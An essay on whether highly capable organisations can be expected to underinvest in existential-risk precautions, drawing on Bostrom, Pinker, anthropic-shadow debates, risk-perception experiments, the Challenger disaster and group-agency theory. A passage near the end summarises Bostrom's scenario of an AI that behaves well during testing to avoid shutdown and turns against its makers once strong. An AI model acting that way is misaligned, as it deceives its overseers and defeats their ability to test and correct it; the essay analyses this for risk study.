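# Whether capable organisations can be expected to underinvest in existential-risk precautions

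## What did Bostrom claim, and what would make it a prediction?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. Some of that risk comes from natural events, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, and some comes from technology, such as engineered organisms or artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Organisations do most of the work on such technologies, so they largely decide how much precaution to take. Precaution here means any sacrifice of money, time or opportunity that lowers the chance of a catastrophe. It includes research, testing and safeguards, as well as delaying or abandoning a project. An organisation underinvests if it takes less precaution than a stated benchmark requires.

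In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about minds that greatly outperform human ones, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned against counting on competence alone to ensure adequate precautions against existential risk, even though a company that could do nearly everything well would presumably notice that its product might kill its customers. The warning takes up about half a page, and it is easy to read more into it than he wrote.

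### The passage in chapter 3

Bostrom describes several ways an intellect could outclass people. It could work like a human mind but far faster, be of higher quality, or combine a very large number of ordinary minds. He calls the combined system a collective superintelligence if its performance far exceeds that of any present system across many general domains.

Bostrom sets a high bar for collective superintelligence. A 50% larger world population would not meet it, and neither would schools that taught six hours of lessons in four. MegaEarth would meet it. This is an imaginary planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

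Just before introducing MegaEarth, Bostrom expects some readers to object that modern society, with its wrecked environment and unwise politicians, does not look particularly intelligent. He replies that nothing in his definition of collective intelligence implies that a more collectively intelligent society is better off, or even wiser, and he does not argue about society's record. He takes wisdom to be "the ability to get the important things approximately right".

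Bostrom illustrates this with an organisation that has a vast staff of knowledge workers and coordinates them extremely well. It can run most kinds of business, invent most kinds of technology and optimise most kinds of process. It might still get "a few key big-picture issues entirely wrong". For example, it might fail to take proper precautions against existential risks, and then go through "a short explosive growth spurt that ends ingloriously in total collapse". Bostrom still counts it as a collective superintelligence if its problem-solving ability is high enough.

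Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he measures a collective's intelligence by how well it performs across a wide range of domains. Wisdom depends on how it handles a small number of questions with very high stakes. An organisation that handles 999 out of 1,000 decisions superbly can be intelligent by this measure but still unwise, if the one it gets wrong is whether to run an experiment that could kill everyone.

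The word "approximately" also matters, because it means that wisdom does not require brilliance. Later in the book, Bostrom imagines a world with a single, well-coordinated political authority without rivals, which he calls a singleton. If it were patient and alert to existential risk, he thinks, it could steer safely towards an enormous future with no more technology or brainpower than humanity has now. It could go slowly and put off dangerous inventions. On his account, humanity lacks only the unity and wisdom to do this.

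### What the passage establishes

Bostrom is careful to claim only a possibility. He writes that it is "possible to imagine" the organisation, that it "might" get things wrong, and that it "may" fail to take precautions. He argues that his definition of collective intelligence does not include wisdom, that one can consistently describe an organisation with plenty of intelligence and too little wisdom, and that intelligence therefore does not guarantee wisdom. This argument is sound, and it is all he needs in that chapter, where his purpose is to stop readers from including every admirable trait in one concept.

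Bostrom shows that an organisation can be highly capable (C) and still underinvest in precaution (U). This is almost no evidence of how often capable organisations underinvest, just as the fact that a chess grandmaster could be a poisoner is almost no evidence of how many are. A prediction concerns the probability of U given C, or P(U | C), and Bostrom's story fits a value of one in a million as well as it fits 99%.

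Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom gives reasons to think that capability helps. In chapter 14 he discusses the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligent machine to its makers' purposes. He suggests that more capable societies and individuals are more likely to see why it needs solving, because that takes foresight. He also expects a superintelligence to make fewer mistakes than people and to be better at recognising when precautions are necessary.

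The probability that a capable organisation underinvests, P(U | C), can be lower than the figure for less capable organisations and still be high. Underinvestment is a shortfall relative to need, and capability also raises the need. An organisation that can invent most kinds of technology will invent more of the dangerous kinds, and sooner. If its judgment improves by half while the hazards it creates grow tenfold, it is less safe than before despite its better judgment.

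### How capable is a capable organisation?

Collective superintelligence is too demanding a standard for a question about real companies. Here, a capable organisation means an organisation of humans, AI systems or both that can do most economically valuable tasks. This definition keeps the part of Bostrom's description that concerns businesses and technologies, but drops the requirement that the organisation far exceed everything that now exists.

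Bostrom's definition is also close to the one OpenAI adopted for its own goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its 2018 Charter describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's definition covers only AI systems, while Bostrom's knowledge workers could be people. OpenAI also compares its systems with humans, while Bostrom compares his collective with the best system of any kind. But both definitions are based on the breadth of useful work, and both require only "most" of it. Neither requires getting the important things right. OpenAI's founders did not assume that this would follow automatically, or they would not have needed to make it their mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2026) still states this mission in the policy agenda it published in June.

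The definition of AGI has become less clear. According to *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), a Tech Trenches newsletter article critical of OpenAI, the Charter's wording stands, but press reports describe a different test in the company's 2023 contract with Microsoft, which is whether systems can generate at least $100 billion in profit. When OpenAI launched the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought the company had reached AGI. This was an opinion, and Tech Trenches notes that the launch materials did not include results on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations.

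An organisation could pass these tests without taking enough precautions. If AI systems did all the work in Bostrom's organisation, it would meet the Charter's definition, and probably the profit threshold, right up to the collapse.

The more broadly "capable" is defined, the less room it leaves for the error. In chapter 6 Bostrom lists six areas in which an AI might far surpass everyone else, including technology research, economic productivity and strategising (forecasting, setting priorities and planning for distant goals). The knowledge workers clearly excel at research and production. If they also excelled at strategising, it would be hard to see how they could cause their own total collapse through an oversight. So Bostrom's story works best for an organisation that is very good at most things but poor at long-range planning. The standard of "most economically valuable tasks" allows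 for this weakness but gives no reason to expect it.

### Too little by what standard?

An organisation's precautions could be judged "proper" by at least three benchmarks: its own goals, the interests of everyone alive, or those interests plus the interests of future generations. Under each benchmark, a precaution is worth taking, roughly, when the reduction in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss exceeds the cost. The benchmarks differ in which losses they count.

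Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, cares only about that value, and spends $20 million a year on safety. Its engineers propose another $50 million of testing, which would lower the chance that the product kills everyone by one in a thousand. A catastrophe would lose the company $10 billion, so the testing is worth a thousandth of that to the company, or $10 million. The managers reject the proposal, and by the benchmark of the company's own goals they are right that $20 million is enough. But if the benchmark is the lives of the roughly eight billion people at risk, $20 million is much too little, because the extra testing would avoid eight million expected deaths at a little over six dollars each.

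(The managers and shareholders would die too, of course. Whether their wish to live enters into the company's goals is a separate matter, and the example assumes that it does not.)

Counting future generations changes the calculation again. Bostrom estimates that about 10³⁵ human lives could follow if our descendants settled habitable planets around other stars, and he regards this as a low figure. Suppose $50 million bought a cut in risk of only one in a trillion. That would avoid less than a hundredth of one expected death among people now living, which is very poor value for the money, but it would be extremely good value if the 10³⁵ future lives also count. In chapter 14 Bostrom distinguishes two moral outlooks that correspond roughly to these two benchmarks. The person-affecting view considers people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide, while the impersonal view counts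 everybody equally, including those who will exist only if things go well.

The size of a sensible budget is a question for economists as well as moral philosophers. But if the benchmark is the spending that 10³⁵ lives would justify, nearly every organisation underinvests, and so does every government. A prediction that capable organisations will fall short of that benchmark is likely to be true but not very informative, because it would also be true of incapable ones. The prediction becomes more surprising as the benchmark becomes less demanding, and it is most surprising when an organisation fails by its own standards.

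Bostrom does not specify a benchmark. His wording suggests that it is the organisation's own goals, since he speaks of getting an issue wrong and of an inglorious end, and the organisation itself collapses. The company in the example gets nothing wrong by that benchmark. Its managers know the odds, calculate the expected loss and accept the risk because their calculation leaves out other people's deaths.

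That is a failure of a different kind, and Bostrom has room for it too. He closes the passage with the remark that powerful information-processing systems can be "neither inherently good nor reliably wise", and refers the reader to chapter 7, where he argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Philosophers know this as the orthogonality thesis. An organisation can therefore neglect a risk because it misjudges the danger, or because it sees the danger and does not care enough. Remedies for misjudgment, such as better forecasting, do nothing about indifference. (Both descriptions take for granted that an organisation can judge and care at all, which some philosophers dispute.)

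Underinvestment is also different from disaster. An organisation can suffer a disaster despite taking every precaution the benchmark requires, or avoid one for decades despite being reckless. In Bostrom's story neglect leads to collapse, but that link is a narrative choice. A prediction about precaution has to be about what organisations do beforehand, given what they could have known.

### From "could" to "should be expected"

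A usable prediction would state which organisations it covers, which benchmark they will miss, and how often. "How often" is ambiguous, which matters when a single failure is enough to cause an existential catastrophe. If ten capable organisations each have an independent one-in-ten chance of underinvesting badly, any particular one probably won't, but the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone who says that capable organisations "can be expected" to neglect existential risk may mean the typical organisation or the worst one, and the claim is much harder to establish for the typical one.

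The prediction also needs premises that Bostrom's passage does not contain. If the neglect comes from misjudgment, something must explain why skill at ordinary business does not carry over to unprecedented dangers. Bostrom hints at an explanation when he discusses what collectives do well. They excel at problems that people can break into parts, work on in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. They may do worse on problems whose parts all depend on one another and whose solution nobody can check step by step, and he gives some strategic thinking as a possible example. Preventing a catastrophe that has never happened could well be such a problem.

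*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives an example that supports the same point. If someone steals chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain, an employee can react as quickly as any individual would, but the company itself decided how to respond months or years earlier, when it worked out its procedures. Shops know about theft because it happens every day, whereas no company has such experience of the end of the world. A commenter on the guide adds that a scientific community can take in only a small part of what its members discover. Somebody among MegaEarth's 700,000 geniuses would surely have spotted the danger, but the people in a position to act might not have read the paper.

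Yet weak judgment alone does not imply underinvestment. An organisation that is bad at estimating unfamiliar risks might overestimate them and waste money on unnecessary precautions. To predict underinvestment, one has to show that organisations tend to underestimate these risks.

Incentives could bias an organisation's judgment towards neglect, and they could also produce neglect without any error. In chapter 14, Bostrom describes a technology that brings a small benefit to whoever invents it and a larger harm to everybody. Each would-be inventor reasons that someone else will build it anyway, so they may as well collect the benefit. Even a fairly altruistic person could reason like this. But the argument applies only if there are rivals, or at least outsiders who bear the harm, and in Bostrom's story the organisation in chapter 3 has neither. If it comprised all of humanity, there would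 be no living outsiders to bear the harm. Incentives may therefore give a strong reason to expect neglect from one company among many, but a much weaker reason to expect it from a united world, where neglect would have to come mainly from misjudgment or indifference to future generations.

Finally, the prediction needs evidence that real organisations behave this way, and to a degree that matters. Bostrom offers no cases in the passage, and when his imagined reader brings up the failings of modern society, he sets them aside. Direct evidence is unavailable, because no existential catastrophe has happened and nobody would be left to study one. Researchers can instead examine smaller disasters, how much companies spend on preventing them, and how firms behave when they say openly that their products might be catastrophic. A list of disasters includes only the organisations that failed, so it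 must be compared with cases where an organisation saw a danger in time and paid to avoid it. Applying findings about a bank or a carmaker to a capable organisation is also an extrapolation, because even a well-managed bank or carmaker can do only a small share of all economically valuable tasks.

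## Does skill at ordinary business carry over to unprecedented catastrophes?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks it does. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and in an essay adapted from it for the *Globe and Mail*, he argues that stories about disaster from superintelligent AI depend on humans being gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet "so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" before testing it. One could make the same objection to Bostrom's organisation. If it can invent most kinds of technology, it presumably knows how to test them.

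In the book, Pinker describes AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting. He borrows a remark from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that stay up, because they just call it building bridges. A bridge that collapses is a failed bridge, however cheap and elegant it was, and a firm whose bridges kept collapsing would run out of customers. So it is hard to see how an organisation could become good at most things while staying bad at preventing its products from killing people. Skill at prevention is part of what made it capable. (Russell himself takes the danger from AI seriously, and holds up bridge-building as a standard his own field has yet to meet.)

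### Learning without feedback

Bridge builders learned their skill partly from bridges that fell down. In 1940 the wind shook the new Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State to pieces, four months after it opened, and designers of long bridges have tested models in wind tunnels ever since. Most business skill grows in a similar way. A company sets a price, sees the sales figures and changes the price. It learns because results come often, it can trace them to a decision, and it survives its mistakes.

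An existential catastrophe gives no second trial, which is awkward for Pinker given his own account of knowledge. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him in the book as saying that people gain knowledge by forming explanations and "testing them against reality". He was arguing that speed alone would not let a computer know everything, but the point also applies to an organisation that wants to know how to avoid an existential catastrophe.

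An organisation can learn very little about its risk of causing a catastrophe from how long it has gone without one. Suppose a company's work carries a constant annual risk of killing everyone, and its managers want to know whether that risk is 1% or 0.1%. Over a century, the higher figure adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe and the lower one to less than 10%. The chance of getting through 20 years safely is 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, if the annual risk is 1%, and 0.999²⁰, or 0.98, if it is 0.1%. So 20 clean years favour the lower figure by only 1.2 to 1. A manager who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now be about 55% confident in the lower one. To reach odds of 10 to 1 in its favour, the company would need a clean record of about 250 years.

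A warehouse that ships 1,000 parcels a week can find out much more easily whether it mislabels 1% of them or 0.1%. One week without a mistake would favour the lower figure by more than 8,000 to 1. If the true figure is 1%, about ten customers a week will complain and the manager will act.

The market is also slow to weed out reckless companies. If 100 companies each ran an independent 1% annual risk of destroying themselves, about 82 would still be in business after 20 years. The survivors would also have saved money on safeguards, so investors might well think them better managed than their careful rivals.

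### Does survival count as evidence?

Even 1.2 to 1 may be too high. Nobody could look back on a catastrophe that had killed everyone, so the absence of one from the record may show nothing. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue along these lines in *Anthropic Shadow*. The shadow is the set of disasters that people cannot find in their own past because those disasters would have prevented them from existing.

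Their simplest model concerns a single supervolcanic eruption. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of an eruption during some long period, and suppose an intelligent species has only a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption, and the species survives on about 50 of the 500 that do. That leaves 550 planets with someone to study the geology, and on 50 of them, or one in eleven, they find evidence of an eruption. The true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

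In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, the proportion of survivors with one in their past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). This proportion understates P by a factor that grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to extinguish humanity we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They mainly have in mind natural hazards such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from traces on Earth. They note that deep history is rarely much of a guide to man-made hazards. But if their reasoning is sound, it should also apply to a company's clean record with a product that could have killed everyone.

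In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) replies that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had other evidence. Long survival is a sign that deadly events are rare, but given that we have survived, the record understates how often they happen. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a reliable guide if the record is long enough.

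He argues that the factor of 5.5 applies when the chance of an eruption is already known. Someone who knew that the chance was one in two should expect survivors to have seen fewer eruptions than that. It does not follow that survivors who have seen few eruptions should multiply their estimate by 5.5. That would be base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes by reading a test result without considering how common the disease is.

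A second set of 1,000 planets shows how the cancelling works. On these the chance of an eruption is only 5%, so about 950 have none, and the species survives on five of the other 50. If an inhabitant of one of the 2,000 planets finds no trace of an eruption, she could be on any of 500 planets in the dangerous set or 950 in the safe set, so the odds favour the safe set by 1.9 to 1. An observer on a distant world, whose life never depended on any eruption, would get the same odds by dividing 0.95 by 0.5.

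Thomas compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history from a planet with no risk of extinction. Both know the same facts about Earth. If Jill should conclude that eruptions are rare, it is hard to see why Jack should not conclude the same. Toby Crisford had earlier criticised the anthropic shadow argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), using an imaginary planet where the colour of the sky is related to past catastrophes. He points out that the inhabitants learn nothing from the colour that they cannot learn from the historical record.

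The dispute is about whether to count one's own survival as evidence. If the geologist takes her survival as given and looks only at the survivors within each set, she compares 500 out of 550 with 950 out of 955, and the odds shrink to 1.1 to 1. Thomas acknowledges that his view rests on contested choices about how to reason from one's own existence. But the case of Jack and Jill is persuasive, and it puts the burden of proof on those who think the two should disagree.

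The answer makes little difference to a company deciding on precautions. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, the dispute is over whether 20 years without one favour the safer hypothesis by 1.2 to 1 or not at all, and either way a clean record should not reassure anyone much.

### Rare events in the laboratory

Most people find a clean record reassuring. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between two gambles that paid two cents a point. Half the students read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, free of charge, to see the outcomes before choosing one to play for real money.

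Each student faced three of the six problems, so each percentage below is based on about 25 people. The first column gives the option with the better average payoff.

| Better option on average | Alternative | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose it after pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
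| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third problem most resembles a decision about precaution. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% risk of losing 32. Most of those who had read the odds chose the certain loss, while most of those who had learned from pressing the buttons took the risk. In all six problems, people who read about a rare event gave it too much weight in their choices, while people who learned from experience gave it too little. The difference was statistically significant in every problem except the second.

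Small samples explain much of this. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button, and an event with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven presses. In the fifth problem, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32-point prize. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. When the rare event was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble containing it 92% of the time, while those who had seen it at least as often as expected chose that gamble half the time.

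Psychologists disagree about how to interpret the result. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that the students might have been reasoning sensibly from unlucky samples, according to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013). Barron and Ursino maintain that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. The dispute matters for remedies because better statistics would be enough for people misled only by small samples. But on either account, an organisation neglects a rare event when its record is too short, as every available record is for an existential catastrophe.

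The participants were students playing for cents, and the rarest event in the experiment had a probability of one in forty. Also, nobody has experienced human extinction, so anyone who worries about it must have learned of it from a description, and people who read descriptions gave rare events too much weight. On this evidence, a company that had just read a frightening report might spend too much on precautions.

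Vivid stories about unlikely disasters can lead capable people to overreact and waste a great deal of money, and Pinker gives two examples. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail at midnight on 1 January. Organisations around the world spent about $100 billion on repairs, but he reports that many countries and small businesses that had made no preparations had no trouble either. (Some of them may have been running software that other people had fixed.) He also blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on American fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

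The effect of a warning may not last, however. In later experiments, people read the exact odds and then saw the results of their repeated choices. Offered a certain loss of 1 or a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20, they preferred the certain loss at first, but in fewer than five rounds they switched to the gamble, which usually loses nothing. A company that reads the frightening report and then operates for years without a catastrophe is in much the same position. Its managers may still have the report, but every quiet year gives them another reason to feel that the precautions were excessive.

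### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that a near miss can make people less cautious, even though it reveals a danger that nobody had yet experienced. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure.

In one study, students and NASA employees and contractors judged the manager of a space mission whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded outright, and gave lower ratings only to the one who failed. Good luck therefore protected the manager's reputation, and a manager in that position would have had little reason to change.

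In further experiments, students operated a simulated Mars rover and were given estimates of how likely they were to damage its wheels. All of them received the same data on failures, but some also learned of earlier near misses, in one experiment by reading an extra paragraph. Those students made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. In their view, the near misses made the students feel safer, so they were willing to take risks that the damage estimates alone would have discouraged.

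Surviving a near miss can be a good reason for confidence if a backup worked as designed, but it is a poor one if the organisation was lucky, and people inside the organisation often find it difficult to tell which happened. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur became complacent, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. Organisations can therefore learn from a lucky escape, but only if they recognise that they were lucky.

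### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. After years of studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol had mostly followed their rules, and that over several years those rules had led them to accept a dangerous flaw. Her conclusion contradicted the obvious explanation, that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had overruled the engineers and broken the rules.

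Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings. The designers expected pressure at ignition to squeeze each joint tighter. A test in 1977 showed that the metal bent and opened the joint slightly instead. The engineers argued about this, ran more tests, and agreed that the joint was acceptable because the second ring would hold if the first one leaked.

On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas burned away about a millimetre of a sealing ring in one of the boosters. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. The engineers traced the damage to small holes in a protective putty and changed the way workers applied it. They also cut rings more deeply than the gas had done and found that these still sealed under greater pressure than the booster would produce. This was careful work, but it changed the standard, because the engineers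 now considered a certain amount of damage safe.

When the damage returned in 1984, they found that it was within the new limit and approved the next flight. Vaughan describes a cycle that NASA repeated many times: a signal of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged the increased risk, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each safe return became evidence at the next review. She calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

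The warning signs grew worse in 1985. In January, after some unusually cold nights in Florida, gas blew past a first ring and left soot behind it. In April, a first ring in a booster's nozzle joint burned through, and the gas began to damage the backup ring. NASA responded by formally restricting further launches, then waived the restriction before every flight that followed.

On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, with freezing weather in the forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA's managers asked for their evidence. The engineers' chart showed only the flights with damaged rings, and because one of those had taken place on a warm day, the connection with cold looked weak. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage, and found that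 rings had been damaged on all four of the coldest flights but on only three of about twenty warmer ones. Without this comparison, the engineers could not make the kind of quantitative case that NASA's reviews normally demanded. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and withdrew the objection.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That record was 79% likely if the engineers were right and almost certain if the managers were, so it favoured the managers' estimate by less than 1.3 to 1. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights over the whole programme.

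The second was *Columbia*, in 2003. Foam from its fuel tank had punched a hole in its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan, who helped with the official investigation, saw the same process there. Even after losing *Challenger*, NASA had learned more about O-rings than about how it judged risk.

*Challenger* is a single case, and Vaughan's reading of it is open to dispute. The commission put more weight on schedule pressure and a weak safety organisation, which would make the case more about incentives than misjudgment. Researchers study *Challenger* because it ended badly, but every complicated machine operates with some known defects that its engineers have examined and accepted, usually rightly. Accident statistics for whole industries are therefore a better guide to how often this goes wrong.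 Still, the case is evidence against the idea that engineering competence is enough to ensure safety, because NASA's engineers investigated each anomaly, measured it and set a limit for it, and these are the habits that Pinker relies on.

### Which hazards does Pinker's argument cover?

Pinker's argument is strongest for hazards that give warning shots, meaning failures serious enough to notice and small enough to survive. Examples include aircraft, bridges, and AI products whose mistakes annoy or injure people long before they could threaten everyone. Ordinary skill carries over to such hazards because preventing a large failure mostly means preventing many small ones. A capable organisation should therefore handle them better than an incapable one, though skill doesn't guarantee success. NASA had several years of warning shots before the *Challenger* disaster and misread them.

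The argument also has some force where there have been no warning shots but the mechanism is well understood. As Pinker points out, it is technically feasible to track large asteroids and nudge a dangerous one off course, although no civilisation has experienced a major impact. Astronomers can calculate an orbit without waiting for a collision. Ćirković and colleagues make a similar point about black holes. We can be confident that one will not destroy the Earth tomorrow because we know what is in our part of the galaxy, and this knowledge does not depend on our having survived so far. Physicists also relied partly on theory when they reviewed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider before switching it on.

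The hardest hazards come with neither warning shots nor a trustworthy theory. Pinker's appeal to testing assumes that tests would work for these hazards, which is the point in dispute. A test helps only if the failure can appear during the test, the testers can survive it, and the system behaves in the test as it will in use. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that fails the last condition. While it is weak, it behaves well because its makers would otherwise shut it down, and it stops behaving well once it is strong enough to resist them. Its developers would have years of excellent test results showing that each smarter version was safer than the one before, and would wrongly expect the next version to be safe too.

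AI systems may not behave like this, and Pinker thinks the fear that they will confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. In the book he says the way to deal with a malevolent and tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" is simply not to build one. That is good advice for anyone who can recognise such a computer in advance, but an organisation that knew only the test results would have no particular reason to stop.

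How an organisation learns about a danger can affect whether it spends too much or too little on precautions. An organisation that first meets a strange new danger in a vivid report could easily spend too much. One that has worked with the danger for years without a catastrophe is more likely to spend too little, especially if it has had a few lucky escapes. A capable organisation tends to be in the second position with its own technology. Its long record of success is genuine, but hardly any of that record is relevant to the failure that would matter most.

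## Is a company or a society the kind of agent that can neglect a risk?

People and their machines already do every economically valuable task, so society as a whole passes the test of "most economically valuable tasks" more easily than any company could. Yet many people who study existential risk think society takes far too little precaution against it. If they are right, being able to do most tasks well does not ensure that a collective will guard adequately against its own destruction.

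If this argument by analogy works, Bostrom's organisation is no longer imaginary. One could resist it by denying that society can neglect anything. An agent can neglect a risk only if it has a goal that the risk threatens, is in a position to notice the danger, and can do something about it. Society has no central body that weighs dangers, and no goals apart from those of its members. On this view, only the members of a society can neglect existential risk, not the society itself.

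Another objection is that something has gone wrong, but the cause is poor coordination. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion and is worth $100 million to each of 190 countries, or $19 billion in total. No country will pay $5 billion for a $100 million benefit, and each hopes that the others will pay. Nobody buys the safeguard, even if every government has judged the danger correctly. An organisation that controlled all 190 budgets would buy it, so the countries' failure is weak evidence of how such an organisation would behave.

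Society has no goals of its own to fall short of, but it can still underinvest in precautions by the standard of everyone's interests. A hundred boat owners on a lake can have too few life jackets between them without forming a group mind, and people can drown as a result. "Neglect" may be the wrong word for this, since society's own misjudgment or indifference cannot explain the shortage. The explanation has to come from the individuals and from the rules and incentives that connect them, and some economists think the same is true of companies.

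### Is a company more than its contracts?

A company looks much more like an agent than society does, since it has a board, a budget and usually a strategy. But in 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling wrote that most organisations are "simply legal fictions" that serve as a nexus for contracts among individuals, such as shareholders, lenders, managers, staff and suppliers. They compared a firm's behaviour to that of a market. They thought that asking what a firm's objective should be, or whether it has a social responsibility, was as misleading as attributing motives to the wheat market.

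In *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition* (2020), Gindis reads their definition of the firm as a nexus of contracts partly as a response to American society and politics in the early and mid-1970s. An earlier article (Gindis, 2009) criticised economists who either deny that the firm exists or reduce it to the sum of its parts. The definition does seem to leave something out, because a company can replace every employee and shareholder over fifty years and still owe the same debts, make the same engines and follow the same bad practices.

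Even if Jensen and Meckling are right that a company has no mind of its own, it can still take too little precaution. Their paper is largely about managers who own only part of the firm. A manager with 2% of the shares who skips a tedious safety review avoids all of the tedium but bears only 2% of the expected loss to shareholders. If enough managers do this, the company becomes dangerous even though nobody has misjudged anything.

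The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that some groups are agents, over and above the individuals in them. Roughly, a group is an agent if its procedures give it beliefs and goals of its own, on which it acts fairly consistently. A company with a working board can meet this standard, unlike the people waiting at a bus stop. List and Pettit use a puzzle about voting to support the claim that a group can have a belief of its own.

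### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three directors must decide whether to buy a safeguard. They all agree that the company should buy it only if the hazard is serious and the safeguard works.

| | Is the hazard serious? | Does the safeguard work? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

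Each director is consistent. B does not want to spend money on equipment that won't work, and C does not want to spend it on a minor hazard. But if the board takes a majority vote on every question, its minutes will show that it accepted both reasons for the safeguard and then rejected the safeguard. An investigator who read the minutes after an accident would call this neglect, even though every director had followed his or her own judgement.

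Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts, where several judges must agree on a verdict and on the reasons for it. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), versions of it date back to 1922, but List and Pettit gave the first mathematical treatment of the legal problem in 2002. They proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it allows members to hold any consistent set of views, gives them equal weight, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

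To be consistent, a board must therefore sometimes adopt a position that most of its directors reject. It can vote on the two premises and accept what follows from them, which means buying the safeguard although B and C oppose it. Or it can vote only on the purchase, which leaves it with no agreed reason for refusing. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) calls these the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. List and Pettit infer that a group's beliefs are not simply those of most of its members.

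The US Supreme Court faced the dilemma in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), which *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) uses as its introductory example. The defendant was entitled to a new trial if his confession was involuntary and had affected the verdict. A majority of the justices accepted each premise, but only four of the nine accepted both. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought the confession was voluntary, but he deferred to his colleagues on that point and cast the deciding fifth vote for a new trial, which made the ruling consistent with the majority's view on each premise.

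A vote on the purchase alone can block a safeguard that the premise-based procedure would approve, but it can never approve one that the premise-based procedure would block. Anyone who votes to buy the safeguard must accept both premises, so a majority for buying guarantees a majority for each premise. However, each premise can have majority support without a majority for buying.

The result reverses if the people who want to go ahead bear the burden of proof. Suppose the company may launch a product only if the design is sound and the tests were adequate, and the directors vote in the same pattern as before. Under the premise-based procedure, the company now launches the product, but if the directors vote only on the launch, it does not. So voting only on the final decision makes a company more careful if the people who want a project must show that it is safe, and less careful if the people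 who want a precaution must show that it is necessary. On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, the burden of proof fell on the engineers who asked for a delay.

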